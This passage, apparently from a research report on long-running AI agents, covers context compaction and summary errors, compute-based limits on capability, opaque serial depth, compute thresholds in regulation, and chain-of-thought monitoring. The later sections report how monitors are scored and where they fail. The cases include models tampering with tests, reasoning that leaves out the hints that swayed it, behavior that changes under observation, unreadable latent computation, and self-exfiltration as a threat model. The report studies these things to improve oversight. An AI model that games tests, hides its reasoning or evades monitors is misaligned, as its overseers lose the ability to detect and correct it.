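| Steps completed | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, no summary, edited files | Coding, no summary, original files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
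| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

A search agent's findings exist only in its text, so a later handover puts more of them at risk. A coding agent's edits are saved on disk, so they remain available after a handover. At the last handover point, an agent with no summary solved 71.9% of the tasks when it started from the half-edited files, compared with 15.6% when it started from the original files. The summary added another 14 points, probably because files do not record rejected ideas or unfinished plans.

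These figures exaggerate how much compaction hurts performance in ordinary use. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time passes the three-run filter 73% of the time but would still fail one later run in ten, even with its full history. The step limit also leaves no room for a slower solution. And the coding histories were very short, averaging 2,300 tokens at the first handover point, so the summaries had only about 230 tokens. Real systems summarize much longer histories and usually allow longer summaries.

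Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, compared summaries with full histories on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 84.1% of the tasks with its full history and 76.8% with summaries. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs was 78.6% with the full history and 64.3% with summaries. The full histories reached only about 12,500 tokens on average, so this agent could have kept them.

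### When compaction does harm

If the harm were predictable, an agent could postpone compaction at risky moments. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, looked for warning signs in 590 compactions that other researchers had recorded on AppWorld. Those researchers had restored the apps to their state at each compaction and let the agent continue several times from the old context and several times from the summary. They counted how many of its next actions caused an error or repeated an earlier call.

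Over the next three actions, the summary led to more errors and repeats in 344 of the 590 cases (58%). The average increase was 0.35 actions. In one case, an agent was going through payment requests that it had stored in program variables. With the old context, it made no errors or repeats. The summary described the variables, but they no longer existed, and four of five runs with the summary hit an error and fetched the same requests again.

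The agent's earlier behavior gave little warning of harmful compactions. The best predictor ranked a harmful compaction above a harmless one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Blocking the fifth of compactions with the highest predicted risk prevented 24.7% of the harmful ones, compared with 20% for blocking a fifth at random. The outcome was noisy, since half of the repeated runs at a given point predicted the other half with a score of only 72%. All the data came from one model with a window of 4,096 tokens, so larger windows may behave differently.

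### Removing old text without a summary

In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) propose deleting old text by fixed rules. The agent marks the start and end of each episode of its work and labels the episode as exploration, such as reading files, or action, such as editing them. At the end of an exploration, the agent writes a short description of what it found. For each action, it names the explorations that the action relied on.

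When the text exceeds the budget, software deletes text from the oldest finished actions first, because their effects are already on disk. It deletes from an exploration only after deleting every action that relied on it. Within an exploration, it removes the reasoning first, then long search results, then smaller outputs, and finally the whole episode. It never deletes the user's messages. Because no model rewrites the text, deletion cannot add false facts, but a wrong label or a missing link can make the software delete text the agent still needs.

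Semenov and Dorofeev report a single session in which an agent completed 89 tasks and used 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with a separate session for each task. The tasks were independent, so the session tested whether old text interferes with new work, but not whether the agent keeps what it needs for one very long task. The method can also require a lot of recomputation, because each deletion changes an early part of the text and the server has to recompute the cached keys and values for everything after it.

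### Errors that the summary cannot reveal

A summary can be accurate and still leave out a fact the agent needs next. In another run recorded by Chen, Pan and colleagues, an agent was looking for a name shared by two people. It had partly verified "Tom", the right answer, and had two other candidates left. The summary listed only those two, and the agent never went back to Tom.

Omissions from summaries accounted for about 90% of the failures in one set of tests. Comparing a summary with the original text can reveal false statements, but not which omissions matter, because that depends on what the agent does later. Once the agent is working from the summary, its behavior doesn't reveal this either, because it looks consistent with the summary.

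One solution is to let the agent continue from the old text while another process writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken another two to four steps. A second model checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and whether it supports the same plan. If not, the system corrects the summary before using it. With two open models, this method raised accuracy by up to 8.8 points. It also cut running time by up to 39.7%, because the agent no longer had to wait for the summary.

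In the measured coding runs, 88% of the errors first affected the agent's behavior within three steps, and all the errors in the search runs did so within two. The check cannot catch an omission that matters only much later, such as a missing formatting rule for the agent's final report.

Omissions and false statements in summaries tend to lead to different failures. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that failed agents repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often when the summary left out something critical. Summaries that presented a guess as fact were more common when the agent stopped early with a wrong result (57%) than when it ran out of steps (46%).

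### Notes without a source

Summaries also contain plans, which the model may treat as facts in a later window. Min and Chen collected the compaction instructions from 29 agent systems and found that 21 of them require decisions or next steps. They then examined 667 summaries written with the instructions from OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, using a model to judge whether each entry had a source in the apps' output or the previous summary.

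| Part of the summary | Entries | Without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending requests from the user | 1,384 | 86.1% |

An entry can lack a source without being false. The user's instructions did not count as a source, so a correct restatement of the request could fail the test. Plans also inherently lack a source. Min and Chen add that their judge was strict, which makes these shares upper bounds.

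Some of these entries did cause failures. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that the researchers could analyze, the agent failed by acting on a specific entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any output, and another 3 contradicted an output. In one task, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded the next step as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title on the list, including ones the friend had not asked for.

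As a remedy, Min and Chen delete entries without a source at every compaction. In four combinations of model and test, this increased the share of tasks solved in all three runs by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. Deleting them once would not be enough, because each new summary contained about four unsupported decisions or to-dos, most of them new. Another agent system, Hermes, starts each summary with a notice to treat the summary as background, not as instructions.

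A false entry can still get through, and because the previous summary counts as a source, an entry that passes one check has support at the next. A true note can also become outdated. If a progress file records that all tests pass and a later session changes the code, the note may no longer be correct. An agent can rerun the tests to find out, but many notes, such as the reason for a decision, can't be checked this way.

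Losing old text can help. In the running-sum experiment, models that reread their own mistakes made more mistakes, and removing the earlier turns improved their accuracy. A summary that leaves out a failed attempt may have the same benefit, but it makes the agent more likely to repeat the attempt.

### Memory stored as learned vectors

Xia and colleagues keep the text summary but follow it with as many as 4,096 vectors, placed where ordinary token vectors would go. A separate network produces them from the old history and the summary. It turns each block of up to 1,024 tokens into 64 vectors and compresses further if the history is too long.

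The researchers trained this network in two stages and left the language model unchanged. In the first stage, the model had to repeat a passage using only the vectors made from it. In the second, the model predicted the next response in a recorded task, once with the full history and once with only the summary and the vectors. If these give a possible next token v the probabilities p(v) and q(v), training reduces

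Σ<sub>v</sub> q(v) ln(q(v) / p(v)),

which is zero when the two predictions agree. The vectors therefore learn to supply whatever helps the model continue as it would have with the full history.

In one test, Qwen3.8-27B had to report the main findings of long document collections and cite the right sources. It scored 43.4 with the full text of about 97,000 tokens, 39.8 with a summary, and 43.4 with the summary and vectors, which took up 5.2% as much space as the full text. Adding text of the same length instead of the vectors left the score at 39.8. Almost all of the gain came from better citations.

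Adding the vectors also improved the results of agents:

| Model and test | Summary only | Summary and vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, business workflows | 35.5 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, professional tasks | 33.4 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, command-line tasks | 71.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, web research | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, command-line tasks | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, web research | 84.9 | 89.0 |

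The first two rows are averages of five runs and differ by far more than the variation between runs. The command-line results come from one run of 89 tasks, so those gains are only four and three tasks. On the command-line and web tests, the agents also repeated tool outputs 18% to 30% less often and made 25% to 50% fewer tool errors, which fits the idea that the vectors preserve information about earlier attempts. The agent tests did not include a longer text summary for comparison.

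In the trading experiment, the agent with vectors had gained 5.1% by September 23, while the one without had lost 11.9%. The two accounts bought different things at different times, so their returns can't show which memory was better. A more direct test used 488 cases and compared the first action after compaction with and without the vectors, keeping the summary the same. Another model preferred the action chosen with the vectors in 71% of cases and the one chosen without them in 25%, but nobody carried out the actions to see which worked.

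Xia and colleagues had to train a separate memory network of 1.5 to 1.9 billion parameters for each language model, and their cost figures leave out the computation these networks use. The agent now carries vectors as well as a text summary from one window to the next, and people can't read the vectors.

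## Whether per-step compute can bound a system's capabilities

Summaries and memory files let an agent work for a long time, but the network inside it still does a limited amount of computation for each token. Some critics conclude that no system built on a language model can do certain tasks. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The architecture and the length of the text fix how much computation a model does to produce a token.
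2. Some tasks require more computation than that.
3. A system built on the model therefore cannot do those tasks.

Both premises are true, and the conclusion holds for a model that must answer in one pass, because nothing can finish a task in fewer operations than the task requires. But many systems make thousands of passes and keep the results, so the argument applies to them only if the number of passes is also limited. Similarly, a computer chip does only a few simple operations in each clock cycle, but a computer can solve problems that take many cycles.

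### The claim that language models must hallucinate

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) makes the argument for both language models and agents. The paper drew little notice until Wired covered it. Landymore, in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, quotes co-author Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, on agents: "There is no way they can be reliable."

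The paper estimates that running a model takes about N<sup>2</sup>·d operations, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is the length of the model's vectors. Its theorem states that if a prompt contains a task of size n, smaller than N, that takes at least n<sup>3</sup> operations, a language model or an agent "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem.

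To show that the amount of computation is fixed, Sikka and Sikka counted the operations that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performs on an input of 17 tokens. The total was always 109,243,372,873, whether the input was a question about renewable energy or an equation. This supports the first premise but shows how rough the formula is. For 17 tokens and vectors of 3,072 numbers, N<sup>2</sup>·d is about 890,000, which is too low by a factor of about 120,000. Nearly all the operations come from the model's 3.2 billion parameters, since 2 × 3.2 billion × 17 is about 1.09 × 10<sup>11</sup>. The formula describes only how the number of operations grows once the text is very long.

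For one pass, the theorem's main idea is right, and the limit to TC<sup>0</sup> is tighter still. However, the paper's own examples mostly fail to show what it needs:

- Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n<sup>3</sup> multiplications by the schoolbook method. But the matrices contain 2n<sup>2</sup> numbers, so a prompt that includes them has at least 2n<sup>2</sup> tokens. N<sup>2</sup> is then at least 4n<sup>4</sup>, which is more than the task requires.
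- Sikka and Sikka claim that a model cannot say how many strings of k tokens one can form from a set of n, because listing them takes n<sup>k</sup> steps. But the answer is simply n<sup>k</sup>, which takes a few multiplications to compute.
- Checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest takes about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> comparisons if one goes through every route, as Sikka and Sikka assume. A standard method from 1962 needs about n<sup>2</sup>·2<sup>n</sup> steps, or 4 × 10<sup>8</sup>, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. This still grows exponentially, so it is the best of the three examples.

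The word "hallucinate" also goes beyond the proof. Sikka and Sikka count a right answer as a hallucination if the model didn't carry out the computation. They don't consider that a model could reply that the task is too large for it.

### Extending the theorem to reasoning models

Sikka and Sikka leave a full analysis of reasoning models to later work, but they doubt that written reasoning removes the limit. They point out that each reasoning token still comes from a pass with the same limited computation, and that a single step of a task may need more computation than one pass provides.

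The steps need not be that large, though. In Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine, each step fits within one pass, and polynomially many steps are enough to solve any problem in P. Le and colleagues proved that transformers can solve more problems as the number of steps grows, so extra steps never stop helping.

Sikka and Sikka also object that reasoning models have far too few tokens for many complex tasks. They cite Apple research in which reasoning models failed the Towers of Hanoi puzzle when it had too many disks. This limit is real, but it depends on the number of tokens, which a developer can raise. Meyerson and colleagues later solved the 20-disk puzzle by splitting the work into separate calls to a model.

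When the number of steps a task needs grows exponentially with its size, no realistic number of tokens is enough for large instances. Writing one token for each possible route through 20 cities would take about 470,000 times as many tokens as OpenAI's agents wrote when they solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Ordinary computers face the same growth, so this limit is not specific to language models.

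The paper concedes that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". If so, the same is hard to deny for a single model, because one copy of a model can do anything that two copies exchanging messages can do. It can write the same messages and read them in a new context window, though it may take longer.

### Extending it to agents that check one another

The theorem applies to an agent only if all the agent's computation takes place in the language model, but most agents can also run code. An agent that needs to multiply two large matrices can write a short program, and the processor then does the n<sup>3</sup> multiplications. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) reports that conventional programs solved its test problems in under a millisecond with perfect accuracy, while models reasoned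 at length and often failed. This is a good reason to give models tools, and a model's performance without them is a poor measure of what an agent that has them can do.

Sikka and Sikka also argue that one agent can't reliably check another's work on a hard task, because the check would take at least as long as the task. This is false for matrix multiplication, their own example. One can test whether A × B = C by comparing A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r of zeros and ones. For matrices with 1,000 rows, that takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. If C is wrong, the two results will still match at most half the time, so testing 20 random vectors reduces the chance of missing the error to less than one in a million. They are right, though, that some answers are very hard to check, such as the claim that a route is the shortest possible.

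*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) develops a theory of tasks whose solutions can all be checked. An agent can keep searching until a solution passes, so the main question is how long the search takes, not whether it can succeed. The paper acknowledges that this setting is narrow, because most real problems also require learning from data. The theory therefore answers the Sikkas' argument for problems such as proofs and puzzles, but not for tasks such as forecasting sales, where no one can check the answer in time for it to be useful.

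### Why long tasks remain hard

The best case for the critics is practical. Written steps cost tokens, and each one may contain an error.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves minimum token counts in an idealized model that limits how much information can flow from earlier to later parts of a text. In this model, deciding whether a string of bits contains more ones than zeros, or whether a path connects two points in a network, takes a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input. In TC<sup>0</sup>, a single gate can do the first task, so the result depends on the assumption about information flow. But experiments agreed with the result. Leading reasoning models used roughly twice as many tokens when the input was twice as long, and they failed when limited to far fewer.

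In the tests based on the Chomsky hierarchy, a ranking of formal languages by how complex their rules are, models succeeded less often on problems that took a program longer to solve. Most models also did worse on problems they spent longer on. The paper concludes that more time for reasoning isn't a reliable way to improve results. This correlation alone doesn't support that conclusion, because models write more on problems that are hard for them.

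*LLM Complexity* (2026) compared how many tokens five models wrote on twelve tasks, from sorting a list to choosing entries that add up to a target, using lists of 10 to 100 entries. Token use barely followed the tasks' worst-case complexity. Perhaps the models often failed to carry out a full algorithm, which would support the critics. But worst-case complexity describes the hardest inputs as their size grows without limit, and a generated list of 50 numbers may be much easier. If so, the Sikkas' argument relies on a measure that is a bad guide to what a model needs on ordinary inputs.

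Vishal Sikka's remark about reliability is a separate claim. An agent's reliability depends on how often it makes mistakes and how many of them it repairs, and N<sup>2</sup>·d includes neither number.

### Measuring the reasoning between readable points

Per-step compute does limit how much a system can reason without writing. This limit depends less on the total number of operations in a pass than on how many can run in sequence before the model writes a token.

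Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure this with opaque serial depth. They treat a network as a circuit whose wires carry numbers. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. The network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, which rules out replacing a deep network with a lookup table of every possible input.

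The next step is to mark the points that people can read, normally the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any computation that runs from readable points to the next readable point.

The first example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Every hidden neuron applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplications by different weights can happen at the same time, so together they add one level. Adding four numbers takes two levels, because each gate adds only two numbers at a time.

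| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

In general, adding k numbers takes log<sub>2</sub> k levels, rounded up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same method on Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

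| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | At the maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log<sub>2</sub> T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log<sub>2</sub> T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log<sub>2</sub> T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log<sub>2</sub> T | 11,662 |

The term with T comes from the layers that attend to the whole text. The 27B model has ten of these, and each adds up T numbers twice, once to compute the attention weights and once to combine the values. Doubling the length of the text adds one level to each of these sums, so it adds only 20 levels in total.

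If the 27B model writes 10,000 tokens, the whole computation can have at most 10,000 × 11,662 levels, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>8</sup>. But at most 11,662 of those levels lie between one readable token and the next. A computation that needs more levels than that has to pass through the text.

### Recurrent networks, continuous thoughts and memory

Other designs allow much longer unwritten computations. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the vectors, and K is the number of continuous thoughts. The formulas leave out constant factors.

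| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with | Effect of doubling T or K |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) | Adds a small amount |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | Nearly doubles the depth of a long text |
| Continuous thoughts | K·L(log T + log D) | Doubling K doubles the depth |
| Memory that people cannot read | No limit in terms of L, T and D | Depends on how often the system uses the memory |

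In a recurrent network, each layer passes a vector from one position to the next. The blogger japhba pictures the longest path as a staircase that climbs through every layer and crosses every position. With 62 layers and 10,000 tokens, that path has up to 10,062 steps, compared with 62 in a standard transformer.

Each continuous thought sends its result back to the first layer. If a model like Gemma 3 27B had 10,000 of them before it wrote anything, the whole 1.2 × 10<sup>8</sup> would come between one piece of readable text and the next.

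A memory that people can't read can extend the computation further, because the model can read a vector, work on it, and store a new one for the next session. The vectors that Xia and colleagues add to summaries would do this if the system computed new vectors from old ones. Memory files and summaries in ordinary text don't increase opaque serial depth, however long the agent works.

### What the depth figure leaves out

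All the Gemma figures are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is practically impossible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of one circuit that works. Their open-source calculator does this in seconds but gives results 27% to 29% higher than their hand calculations.

Redwood Research proposed a version with different gates, each of which can apply any function to two 32-bit values. One gate can then do several operations at once, and each of its inputs can carry two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers. This lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. Both figures are correct under their own rules, but bounds for different models are comparable only if they are calculated under the same rules.

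Brown-Cohen and colleagues also conclude from their calculator that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. They compared one with 11.4 billion active parameters to Gemma 3 12B:

| | Mixture of experts | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated depth | 4,096 | 11,268 |
| Layers | 28 | 48 |
| Length of vectors | 2,048 | 3,840 |
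| Length of text | 512 tokens | About 128,000 tokens |
| Depth per layer | 146 | 235 |

If the mixture-of-experts model had 48 layers at the same depth per layer, its depth would be about 7,000, so the number of layers accounts for roughly half of the difference (on a ratio scale). Shorter vectors and a shorter text account for some of the rest. Developers may well choose fewer layers when they use experts, but the comparison doesn't show that the experts themselves reduce depth.

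The choice of which points count as readable can change the bound far more. Some experimental models take a weighted mixture of several token vectors as their next input, instead of one token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these mixtures as readable, because they still consist of tokens and the model's training is unchanged. Redwood Research does not, because the model never saw such mixtures when it learned to predict text. For 1,000 steps of a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,662 if the mixtures are readable and about 11.7 million if they aren't.

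Redwood Research counts written reasoning as readable if its tokens got their meanings from pretraining on material that people can understand, even if later training turns the reasoning into gibberish. This lets researchers calculate the depth before training begins, but a low figure doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the text. Even clear text may record only a result. If one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next as 7, a reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why.

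Depth can also be high for harmless reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs two long normalizations in each of its 61 layers. Each normalization adds about 100 levels, for a total of about 12,200, but takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters. Redwood Research considers this a flaw in its own definition of depth.

### Depth and ability in Astra

A bound on a model's depth doesn't limit the difficulty of the problems it can solve without writing, because a network can learn to use the same number of levels much better. Redwood Research quotes Jakub Pachocki as saying that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Yet in AISI's tests, Astra could solve much longer math problems without writing than earlier models could.

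Depth may still explain part of the improvement. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. On that trend, depth would double only every three to four years if leading developers' training compute keeps growing fivefold each year.

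Reports that Astra reuses some of its layers in a loop started a dispute over whether OpenAI should have used this method. Kahn quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Other experts worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the method and taking it further. Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about keeping the chain of thought useful for monitoring, and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of loops for this reason.

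Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, objects that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning. Reuse adds computation before the next token, as adding ordinary layers would. He is right that a 60-layer network run twice need not be deeper than a 120-layer network run once. But loops make it much easier to add depth, because a developer can run the same layers more times without adding parameters. A model's total depth is therefore more informative than whether it uses loops.

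### Proposals to report depth

In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks AI companies to publish the depth of their leading models and have outsiders verify it. The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes prototypes used only internally, so developers would have to report a new design while they could still easily abandon it.

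Interviews with employees, and a way for them to report false statements, could be enough to verify a company's figure without showing the verifier the architecture. The company could also give the figure as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated by the same method. This would reveal less about the design and reduce disagreements over how to count.

Redwood Research also wants each company to publish a policy on architectures that allow more unwritten reasoning. The company would state which designs it considers risky, what test results would show that they are safe to monitor, and how much performance it would give up to keep reasoning readable. Outside experts would review the evidence regularly, for example every six months.

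In the European Union, companies could include such figures in an existing document, the Model Report. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send this report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. The report covers evaluations and safety measures, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. OpenAI has signed the code. But a report due at release could come too late to influence the choice of architecture, and it would not cover prototypes that never reach the market.

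Companies may object that disclosing depth would reveal trade secrets. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would require them to share some intellectual property, but considers the public interest more important. A more serious technical objection is that the depth figure misses some hidden communication. If agents shared parts of their key-value caches, they could exchange a lot of unreadable information with little increase in depth. Redwood Research therefore also suggests tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

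Companies could also report a model's capability without chain of thought alongside its overall capability, which would show how well the model uses its depth. Unlike depth, capability without chain of thought can't be known before training. The result also depends on how much testers fine-tune the model, because with too little the model may not show what it can do, and with too much it may learn something new.

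### Token budgets in evaluations

Because a system can do more with more steps, an evaluation with a fixed number of tokens and a fixed set of tools gives only a lower bound on its capability. A system that fails under those conditions might succeed with more tokens, a code interpreter, or a better way to store its notes.

Suppose a model needs five reasoning tokens for each entry in a list. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, it can handle lists of up to 400 entries, and with 20,000 tokens, up to 4,000. A tester who allowed only 2,000 tokens would see accuracy collapse just after 400 entries and might wrongly conclude that the model itself can't handle longer lists. Tomlinson and colleagues found such failures when they reduced the budgets of leading reasoning models. In Yang's 2026 physics tests, the starting models gained 36 points on some problems from a larger budget alone.

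More tokens do not always help, as Pan and colleagues found when agents had to choose a direction before the evidence existed. Performance that stays flat across several token budgets suggests that more reasoning of the same kind won't help, though access to new evidence or tools still might.

A score is a valid lower bound on a model's capability only if it wasn't inflated by cheating or memorized answers. Cheating made METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol very uncertain. Because even a valid score is only a lower bound, testers who want to rule out a dangerous capability should report results at several budgets, list the tools the model could use, and say whether scores were still rising at the largest budget. They should also say how that budget compares with what a determined user could afford.

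### Training thresholds and compute spent in use

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the main thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Neither rule counts the computation a model uses after training.

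A developer can therefore stay below a threshold by training a smaller model and letting it reason longer or make more attempts. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that uses more compute for each answer. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the size of the reduction surely differs between tasks.

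Adding the compute used to run a model to the same total would not solve the problem. A model with 100 billion active parameters would have to write 50 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If OpenAI's agents had used a model of that size on the Navier–Stokes problem, their 130 billion tokens would have taken about 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or about a quarter of 1% of the threshold. A popular chatbot, however, could pass the threshold by answering billions of easy questions. A useful rule would have to account for how much compute goes into one task.

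The critics Ansari cites disagree about how much to change compute thresholds. Hooker considers them shortsighted because the relation between training compute and risk is unstable. Watson proposes a weighted set of measures that includes other sources of capability. Pistillo and colleagues would keep the thresholds but add capability evaluations and monitoring after release. Ansari takes a similar view, treating a threshold as a first filter for finding models that need closer attention.

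Filtering models seems the most practical use of a threshold. A developer can estimate training compute before a model exists, while a capability evaluation requires the model itself and its results depend on the tester's budget and tools. But a filter based on training compute alone will miss a small model that becomes capable through heavy use.

Cloud companies could help close this gap, because they provide much of the computing power for both training and use. One proposal would require them to verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI and to keep records. Extending this to everyday use would be harder, because a training run is one large job for a known customer, while everyday use consists of a vast number of small requests, many sent by software. A user could also split a large task among several accounts. Detecting this would require monitoring what people do with the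 models, which raises much greater privacy concerns than monitoring a training run.

Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and found that commercial providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them. But he judged none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. Open-weight models are another gap, because anyone with enough hardware can run them without a cloud provider, and fine-tuning can remove their built-in restrictions.

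## What monitors of long tasks can learn from the text

To find out what a system is doing on a particular task, people need its reasoning, its actions and any other records it leaves, because compute figures and evaluation scores only describe what it might be able to do. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Usually another language model, called a monitor, reads the evidence and flags suspicious text or actions so that the developer can block them or ask a person to look.

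### Why hard tasks should leave readable steps

A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass, so it has to write down intermediate results on hard enough tasks. Korbak and colleagues argue that people can understand this text by default, since models learn from human language. They add that the most severe harms, such as an AI secretly copying itself off a company's servers, probably require planning. A monitor should then be able to read such a plan in the chain of thought.

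Each part of this argument could be wrong. Training might give some tokens meanings that people can't decode, or a chain might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. Some dangerous actions may need little planning, especially once people routinely trust agents with important systems. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning.

A monitor may have reason to expect a model to write out its reasoning either because the model can't finish the task without writing or because it tends to write even when it could manage without it.

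Anything that lets a model compute more before it writes a token, such as latent recurrence or better pretraining, weakens the first ground, the need to write. GPT-6 Astra can already solve 40-minute math problems without written steps, so fewer tasks now require writing. The tendency to write can disappear even if the architecture stays the same. A penalty on long chains of thought could teach a model to skip steps, and training that rewards a chain of thought for looking good could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. A model might also write differently when it knows a monitor is reading.

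The difference between needing to write and tending to write matters most when a monitor finds nothing. A chain of thought with no sign of harm is good evidence that the model did none if it would have had to write in order to do harm, but much weaker evidence if it only tends to write. Monitors have often caught models stating bad intentions openly, with lines such as "Let's hack", but Korbak and colleagues can't tell how many of those models needed to write anything.

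### Scoring a monitor

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with a total of 24 test environments. To score a monitor, researchers must know the truth about each run, and Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper, establish it in three ways:

- Intervention: they change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and see whether the model's behavior changes. The monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that the hint made the difference.
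- Process: they choose math and physics problems that have only a few valid solutions. If the model answers correctly, it must have used one of them, and the monitor has to find signs of it.
- Outcome: they set a task in which the result reveals the behavior. If a coding task is impossible and the tests still pass, the model must have tampered with them.

The score is

(true positive rate) × (true negative rate).

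Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor flags 80 of those and 45 of the 900 honest ones. The true positive rate is 80%, the true negative rate is 95%, and the score is their product, 0.76. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0 because its true negative rate is zero.

The score stays the same if cheating becomes rarer, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. But for the same reason, it doesn't show what share of alarms are real. If only one run in 1,000 involved cheating, the same monitor would raise about 60 false alarms for every real one.

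Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and found that it could monitor most leading models fairly well, though not perfectly. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that read only actions and final answers. A monitor that read everything usually did best.

OpenAI researchers found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. They varied each model's reasoning effort on the same tasks, so the pattern doesn't come from comparing hard problems with easy ones. A small model with high reasoning effort could also match a larger one with low effort and be easier to monitor. The researchers call the extra computation a "monitorability tax".

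Reinforcement learning did not noticeably lower the scores in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI notes that much larger runs might have a different effect.

Asking the model about its answer afterward also helped. The researchers left the original reasoning in context and asked, for example, whether the model had meaningfully used the hint. Most of the improvement came from the new chain of thought, because it revealed more than the models' answers did.

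### Influences that chains leave out

Researchers also commonly use hints to study omissions. If a model switches to the option a hint suggests, the hint influenced its answer, so a complete chain of thought would mention the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

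A model can adopt a suggested answer in one pass without writing that it did so. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated earlier experiments of this kind but made the bad behavior hard enough to require several steps of reasoning. The models then wrote those steps down, where a monitor could read them.

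OpenAI's results are consistent with this. Its models were very monitorable on most groups of tests, but they scored very low on Scruples. It tests whether the reasoning reveals an attempt to please the user, which a model can do without calculation by agreeing with them.

A monitor that reads reasoning is therefore better suited to finding a multistep plan than a small bias. Suppose an agent screens 5,000 job applications and slightly favors graduates of one university. Its reasoning might never mention the university. An overseer could still find the bias by changing the university on a sample of applications and checking whether the agent's decisions change.

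### How much control models have over their reasoning

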